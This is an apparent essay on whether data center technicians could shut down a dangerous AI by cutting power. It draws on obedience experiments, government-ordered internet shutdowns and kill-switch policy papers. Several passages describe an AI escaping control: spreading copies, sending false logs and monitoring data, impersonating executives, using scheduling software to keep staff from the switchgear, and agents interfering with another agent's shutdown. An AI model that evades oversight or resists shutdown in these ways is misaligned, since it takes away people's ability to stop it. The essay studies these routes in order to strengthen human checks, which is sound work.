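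Data center staff usually have more time than the rig's crew did, and a manager's hesitation won't cause an explosion. But as on the rig, several companies share a data center, a shutdown is costly, and the person at the controls may have to wait while managers decide who can approve it. The rig's crew worked in one place and could shout across the bridge, while a data center technician, her supervisor and the tenant's manager might be in three different cities.

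### Orders from a government

Telephone and internet companies also run buildings full of equipment, and governments have ordered them to switch it off. During mass protests in Egypt in January 2011, the authorities told mobile operators to suspend service in some areas and internet providers to disconnect. The British company Vodafone, which ran one of the largest mobile networks, said Egyptian law required it to comply.

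In *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, James Cowie (2011) of the network monitoring company Renesys reported that Egypt's main internet providers dropped off one after another over roughly a quarter of an hour. He thought this looked like people getting phone calls one at a time, not like a central switch. Noor, a smaller provider, stayed connected for a few more days, possibly because it served the Egyptian stock exchange, although nobody confirmed the reason.

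In Egypt, managers apparently made the decision and technicians carried it out. Vodafone said afterward that it had no legal or practical alternative and was worried about its employees' safety. Mobile calls returned after about a day and the internet after about five.

*A Digital Firewall in Myanmar, Built With Guns and Wire Cutters* (Hannah Beech and Paul Mozur, New York Times, 2021) describes the night Myanmar's army seized power, February 1, 2021. Soldiers arrived at telecom companies before dawn and ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet. They also cut wires without knowing what the wires did.

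Later orders went through the ministry to the companies. Telenor, the Norwegian owner of one of the main networks, published some of these orders and objected to them, but carried them out. After about two weeks it announced that it could no longer publish them, citing the safety of its staff as a main concern.

Telenor did resist one demand, to activate equipment for intercepting its customers' calls and messages. Instead of complying, it sold the business in a deal completed in 2022. The network and most of its local staff passed to new owners, who had to deal with the same government. If an AI company or data center operator refused an order, its site could likewise soon have a new owner.

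Both governments controlled the police and the army, and employees could reasonably fear for their safety. American technicians would rarely face that danger. The closest parallel is that the order went through managers, who gave in in Egypt without any public sign that their technicians had a say. If a technician disagreed, most companies would have a colleague take over within hours.

### A stranger on the telephone

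An instruction can also come from someone who has no right to give it. In an experiment that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966 as *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, an unknown man telephoned 22 hospital wards in the evening, said he was a doctor, and asked the nurse on duty to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. The hospital didn't allow telephone orders for medicine, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and none of the nurses knew the caller.

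Twenty-one of the 22 nurses started to give the drug. An observer stopped each of them before she reached the patient, and the capsules contained only sugar. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 students, ten of the nurses and all of the students said they would not give the drug.

Because the nurses' predictions were so far from what their colleagues did, surveys that ask data center technicians the same kind of question may not be reliable either.

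In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with changes. Most of the nurses did not follow the order.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurse had never heard of | A doctor whose name she knew |
| Drug | Invented, so she couldn't know its effects | Valium, which she used regularly |
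| Colleagues | Usually alone | Free to talk to other staff |
| Ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so their study can't show which mattered most. Eleven years had also passed, and nurses may have become more willing to question doctors. Both samples were small. Still, the nurses who refused knew the drug and could ask someone about it, and they refused even though the order came in the name of a doctor they knew. But in a later survey by Sharon Krackow and Thomas Blass (1995), 46 percent of nurses remembered carrying out a doctor's order that they thought could harm a patient.

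Hofling's experiment probably overstates how readily a technician would obey a strange caller asking for a shutdown. Giving medicine is a normal part of a nurse's job, and the nurses in the experiment could have caused trouble by refusing. Cutting power to a working hall is close to the worst mistake a technician can make, and if she does nothing, the hall keeps running and nobody will blame her immediately. The experiment may be a better guide to how she would respond to a call asking her to keep something running or restart it.

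Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, tested in the 1960s how distance from the person giving orders affects obedience. He told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In a standard version of his experiment, 26 of 40 went to the maximum. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. Some volunteers assured him that they were raising the voltage while giving the weakest shock. A manager in another state who tells a technician to open a breaker may likewise have only the technician's word that it was done.

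Telephone fraud shows the same weakness outside the laboratory. For about a decade, a man claiming to be a police officer called fast-food restaurants across the United States and persuaded managers to detain and search their employees. *A Hoax Most Cruel* (Wolfson 2005, Louisville Courier-Journal) reports about 70 such calls. At a Kentucky restaurant in 2004, an assistant manager obeyed the caller for hours, partly because he claimed to have her boss on another line. That hoax ended when a maintenance worker refused to take part and the assistant manager called her boss, who had been asleep.

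Synthetic video makes such deception more convincing. Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of them fakes. He then made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) before checking with head office.

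That July, someone who sounded like Ferrari's chief executive phoned another executive at the carmaker about a confidential deal. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

An impostor can also be an AI. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

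### What made people more likely to comply

Practice seems to have mattered most where people had to act quickly. Texas control rooms had procedures for cutting off customers and used them within minutes. At Strasbourg and Pangyo, nobody had rehearsed shutting down the site, and the Claymore and Tartan managers had no preparation for a fire on someone else's platform. Practice can't explain everything, because Texas utilities also had equipment for disconnecting customers, which OVH lacked at Strasbourg. But a drill would have shown OVH that the equipment was missing.

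A rehearsed procedure also helps technicians recognize a false order. If every real instruction to shut down comes from the duty manager with a work order number, a call that lacks both will stand out. But an impostor who learns the procedure can copy it, and workers who have practiced obeying may question orders less.

People were more willing to act when someone else took the blame. The firefighters at Pangyo asked for the power to be cut, so SK C&C could tell Kakao that it had no choice. Con Edison's operators could not shift the blame this way. Anyone who heard the rebuke on the Deepwater Horizon learned that acting without permission could get them into trouble, even with the rig on fire. A data center operator could reduce this risk to its staff by promising in writing not to punish anyone who follows the shutdown procedure in good faith, much as the 2003 task force proposed for grid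 operators. The promise would have to cover contract workers too, and their own employers would have to agree to it.

Familiarity is a less reliable guide. People probably carry out a genuine order faster when they know the voice, and the Texas utilities already knew ERCOT. But Hofling's nurses obeyed a stranger, and the Arup employee was deceived by faces he recognized. A familiar voice used to be fair evidence that an instruction was genuine, but software can now imitate one from a short recording. The people who escaped deception mostly checked something the caller didn't control, such as a phone number they already had or a shared memory.

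Having a colleague to consult seems to make people less likely to follow a bad order. In another of Milgram's experiments, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 volunteers then went on to the maximum shock. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could talk to each other, and it was a maintenance worker's refusal that ended the hoax in Kentucky. But colleagues can also reinforce a mistake, as the fake ones did at Arup, and consulting them takes time. Requiring two people to agree before anyone opens a breaker would make it harder for an impostor to shut down a hall, but it would also slow down the rightful owner.

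## Are on-site staff a check on AI? The argument premise by premise

Who must agree before a breaker opens matters only if the people at the breaker could stop an AI system. Some writers on AI think human workers are a safeguard because powerful people and institutions can't manage without them. Applied to a data center, this argument has five premises.

1. People will be on the site.
2. Some of them can de-energize enough of it to matter.
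3. An instruction to do so can reach them by a route that neither the AI system nor the company using it controls.
4. They will follow that instruction over a contrary one.
5. The power will stay off.

If all five premises are true, the staff are a check on the AI system. They may not be a check on the company using it, because that company may be paying them.

### Where the idea comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies mostly serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Governments and economies also depend on human work, so they can't neglect workers for long. Workers can strike, and even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who are "humans capable of questioning or refusing orders". If AI did that work, people would lose this influence even if no AI system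 ever rebelled.

A small group trying to seize a country has always needed many other people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that someone could deliberately remove this obstacle by replacing those people with AI systems that can do their jobs and are loyal to one leader.

Both works are about whole societies, where people mostly act by refusing. A soldier who won't fire prevents a shot, but when a data center technician refuses to work, the hall keeps running until enough parts break. Her refusal would take weeks or months to have much effect, so she has to actively intervene to stop an AI system quickly.

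Critics have challenged both works. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like Kulveit's portray technology as driving change and society as passive, so that every feedback loop makes things worse and few people resist much. The campaigns that have already blocked data centers support his point about resistance. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics. Even if Jedlička is right, he has shown only that people will resist somewhere, which could be in a town council rather than a switchgear room.

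A commenter on LessWrong's page for *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI, because he couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. Similarly, a data center owner who gets rid of the workers who might disobey him also loses the people who could shut down his AI for him. That gives even a selfish owner some reason to keep a crew, although he might prefer a small and loyal one.

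### People on the site

Night crews are already small, and owners have reasons to shrink them further. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this can become a feedback loop, in which companies that expect machines to take over a kind of work stop training people for it, and the resulting shortage makes the machines more necessary. An operator who can't find electricians might install more remote controls instead of starting an apprenticeship program.

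So far operators are training people too, and someone still has to isolate and repair the equipment by hand. Large AI campuses will probably have people on site day and night for years.

The argument is more doubtful for smaller sites. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that running a model takes far less computing than training one. Many more places could therefore run a dangerous model than could have trained it, and those places are smaller and harder to spot. An AI system that had escaped its developer might be running in a building with one guard at night or no staff at all.

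### Enough power to matter

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, says in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping an AI in a single building or data center "could be trivially easy". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) warns that there is no single plug to pull, because powerful systems run across many computers. The two statements are compatible because Vermeer was talking about one building and Axios about a whole AI system.

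How hard an AI is to shut down depends on how far it has spread. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider a shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is only in data centers. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they aren't sure a shutdown is technically feasible.

Cutting off a model may not stop the agent that uses it, either. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in the same article as Vermeer, says an agent also needs a harness, a program built around the model. The harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model when it loses the first.

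Vermeer's description of shutdown as "trivially easy" is also optimistic for a crew that has never shut down its building. The shutdown at Strasbourg took about an hour and a half even though nobody objected, and because of redundant equipment, opening one breaker usually doesn't shut anything down.

Still, some AI work can't quickly move to another site. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts software, which anyone can copy, with a site that uses hundreds of megawatts and needs land, transformers and cooling. The staff of such a site could interrupt a large training run, and the company couldn't quickly restart it elsewhere unless it had another site with enough free chips.

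This leaves a fairly narrow set of emergencies in which a person at a breaker is needed. In these, the company can no longer end the computing jobs remotely, but the AI has not yet copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most useful in such cases, against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware.

### A route for the instruction

Nearly every order a technician receives comes through her employer's phones, email or ticketing system. An AI system that gained access to these could delay an order, change it or send its own.

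Colgan and colleagues expect a capable AI to try to manipulate people as well. It might persuade or threaten whoever would otherwise order the shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data so that nothing seemed wrong. Some of its targets could work for the data center operator, which might be "unwilling, unreachable, or compromised".

An official outside the company would have to work out whom to call. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026) uses the term "intervention owners" for those who have technical control of a shutdown and can carry it out. They may not be the AI's developer. At Abilene, the intervention owner for the data halls could be Crusoe, Oracle or a contractor, and an official might not find out which until the emergency was well under way.

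The law doesn't help much yet. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off a runaway AI's power fast enough. If the companies refused to act, the realistic route would be the courts. A bill before Congress would authorize the Department of Homeland Security to shut AI systems down, but it had stalled by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). It would require AI developers to build a shutdown mechanism, but they often have no employees at the breakers. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that it is still unclear who would trigger such a switch and what it would turn off.

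Legal gaps may be common in other AI incidents too. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes Oren Perez's study of 1,213 incidents, about 80 percent of which had no usable way to stop the system. In four out of five of those, he judged the missing element to be legal, not technical. The study covers much more than data centers, so its percentages can't be applied to a data center campus.

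However, a safer route would be cheap to set up. An operator could agree with its local fire service or utility on a code kept on paper, and on a person who would come to the gate if nobody trusted the phones. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends that energy infrastructure have physical shutdown controls only people can operate, because even a very clever AI can't get around a physical limit. Few sites seem to have anything like this today. A company that feared being stopped would be unlikely to do this voluntarily, so a check on the company would probably need a law.

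### Following it over a contrary order

A technician has spent years learning to keep the power on, and she risks her job if she obeys an outsider who turns out to be wrong.

Labor process theory, which studies how employers turn paid time into actual work, gives a more mixed picture. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) reviews this research and explains that employers can buy a person's capacity to work but never fully control her will, so they supervise constantly. They also split jobs into small pieces, which makes workers cheaper to train and cuts them off from the process as a whole. A technician can therefore always refuse, but may know too little to judge when she should. If she services UPS units for a contractor, she cannot tell whether the computers they protect are training a dangerous system or processing invoices.

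A worker may not need to judge whose shutdown order comes first if the site's rules settle that in advance and the crew has practiced. She can then follow the procedure, much as Texas control rooms did in 2021. That works when her employer has agreed to the procedure. The premise is much weaker if the order is to stop something her employer wants to keep running, because she would need backing from a court order or a fire officer, or unusual courage.

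### Keeping it off

A large campus costs its owner money every hour it stands idle, so the pressure to switch it back on starts immediately. Customers who lose service may add to that pressure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data center harms anyone using it for something unrelated to AI, and recommends separating AI computing from other computing.

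Restarting before the AI has been removed could undo the effort to stop it. Gruetzemacher separates *containment*, which stops the AI from operating, from *threat neutralization*, which removes it. A hostile AI might have left dormant copies on other devices, or might try to persuade someone to let it run again.

For the staff, though, keeping the power off is easier than cutting it. Restarting a data hall that has lost power takes many qualified people and hours of work, so a technician who does nothing helps to keep it off. Refusing to work then has the same effect as it does for the soldiers and police Kulveit describes. But the owner can bring in another crew.

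Outsiders can also check whether a site has shut down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests measuring the site's power draw, accounting for any on-site generators, and perhaps using thermal imaging. An inspector would then not have to rely on the company's word or on a control screen that an AI system might have altered.

### What the premises add up to

Suppose each of the five premises independently has a 90 percent chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. For that chance to reach 90 percent, each premise would need to be about 98 percent likely. A single weak premise lowers the total sharply. If four premises are at 90 percent and one is at 30, the chance that all five are true is only about 20 percent.

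These figures only illustrate how doubts accumulate. Nobody has measured any of the premises, and they aren't independent. For example, a site with a large, well-trained crew is likely to do better on most of them. If five premises each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 50 percent, if no two ever fail together, to 90 percent, if they always all fail together.

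The higher figure can be misleading. If all five hold in nine emergencies out of ten, and all fail in the tenth because an AI system has taken over the phones, badge records and monitoring, the staff would succeed 90 percent of the time but fail against the AI they were meant to check. Colgan and colleagues make a similar point about their list of shutdown methods. If several fail at once, it may not be bad luck, since a hostile system would try to make that happen.

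But staff can be worth having even if they aren't reliable on their own. If they had a 59 percent chance of stopping the AI, and an independent safeguard had the same chance, at least one would work 83 percent of the time. The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that controls on energy may fail for only some of the same reasons as controls on software, laboratories or chips. A worker who can open a breaker by hand, without the network, is about as independent of software safeguards as anything on the site.

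### Four cases

In the first case, the owner of a building wants to shut down a tenant's computers and the tenant wants to keep them running. Colgan and colleagues describe a situation that could lead to this, in which a mid-sized firm runs an AI agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center. The agent breaks into hundreds of organizations, including hospitals, while sending the firm false logs. The firm sees nothing wrong, so it would object to a shutdown in good faith.

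If the technicians work for the colocation operator, they will probably cut the power when their supervisor tells them to. The tenant can then sue, and might persuade a judge within hours to order the power back on. In this case the staff are a check on the AI company only because another company decided to use them that way. If the tenant employs the technicians, as some leases provide, the operator's order has to get past the tenant's managers.

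In the second case, the government gives an order to the contractor running a power plant, and the contractor's client objects. The closest real examples are government orders to keep coal plants running. A coal unit in Craig, Colorado, was due to retire at the end of 2025 under a state plan. It broke down 12 days before that, and the US Department of Energy then ordered it to stay available. The main operator, Tri-State, said it had "a policy of 100% compliance" and repaired the unit within weeks, according to CBS News' *Federal government issues emergency order defying Colorado's plan* (2026).

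A federal appeals court threw out one of the department's orders for another coal plant, in Michigan, because the department had exceeded its authority. The department issued a seventh order anyway (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The plant's owner has spent more than $300 million keeping it open.

The coal plants' owners obeyed expensive orders they hadn't asked for, so a plant contractor would probably obey a formal order too, even if its client objected. But the owners had time to consult lawyers, and no client was threatening to cancel their contract that night. The order might also work against anyone hoping to stop an AI. At Southaven, the federal government took xAI's side, and the Defense Department revealed that Grok had helped fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war (DiGangi 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data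 center gas turbine lawsuit*).

In the third case, the night technician gets a call in a synthetic voice that she recognizes as an executive's. A crew willing to obey is a liability here, because the caller might want a shutdown to damage a competitor or demand money. More worryingly for the argument, the caller might countermand a real shutdown, and she would find that order easier to obey. Calling back on a known number won't help if the impostor also controls the phone system. She then needs a check that doesn't pass through the network, such as the paper code or a person at the gate.

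In the fourth case, work orders, schedules and pay all come through software, and the site has no manager. An AI system that controlled this software could send the one technician who knows the switchgear to another building, give her the night off or cancel her badge, without needing anyone to disobey an order. Each step would look like ordinary administration. People would still be on the site, so the first premise would still be true, but they would have little influence over what happened there, which is Kulveit's worry on a small scale.

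The software might interfere even if people were trying to stop a different system. In a September 2026 study that Financial Express describes, researchers tested 17 AI models to see whether one agent would interfere with the shutdown of another. An agent interfered in 38.3 percent of test runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 percent of control runs. These controlled experiments don't show that scheduling software would do the same in a working data center.

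Technicians in this position would need a way, outside the software's control, to reach each other and someone in authority. A union could provide one, since its officers have their own phone lists and don't depend on the employer's pay system. A named duty manager who lives nearby and has met the crew could also provide one.

### Why operators limit their staff

The argument assumes that cutting the power would be the right thing to do. Staff who can stop a site on their own judgment can also stop it out of anger, for a bribe, by mistake, or because a person or an AI system has convinced them that a harmless system is dangerous.

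Even very trustworthy staff would cause a problem at scale. If 30 people on a campus could each shut it down, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of doing so without good reason, the campus would have an unjustified shutdown about every 33 years. A company with 100 such campuses would have about three a year. If a real emergency occurred at each campus once in a thousand years, there would be 30 unjustified shutdowns for every justified one. These numbers are invented, but such emergencies are surely rare, and the rarer they are, the more likely it is that a shutdown staff start on their own is a mistake or sabotage.

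Such mistakes could hurt people outside the company, because hospitals, banks and emergency services may depend on the computers in the hall. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that triggering a switch too aggressively or without clear standards could cause disruption and economic harm. He was talking about official kill switches, and the worry applies more strongly to an individual with no standards to follow.

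Operators therefore have good reasons to restrict who can touch the switchgear, require written procedures and watch for insiders. Each restriction also moves the decision to cut power away from the staff and toward whoever writes the procedures. With enough restrictions, the staff could shut down the AI if the company ordered it but would have no practical way to do so against the company's wishes.

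Gruetzemacher's framework also leaves little room for a technician to act on individual judgment. He wants automatic circuit breakers, which people can reset quickly, to guard against accidents. If an AI is deliberately resisting control, he wants measures that escalate step by step and are authorized at the national-security level.

One compromise would be to let staff cut the power only on an order they can verify, but protect anyone who reports a concern to a regulator or refuses to restart a hall before someone has investigated. A saboteur would gain much less from the right to refuse a restart than from the right to cut the power, because the hall is already off. Refusals would still be expensive, because an idle hall earns nothing, and a company that was sure the technician was wrong would soon look for someone else to restart the hall.
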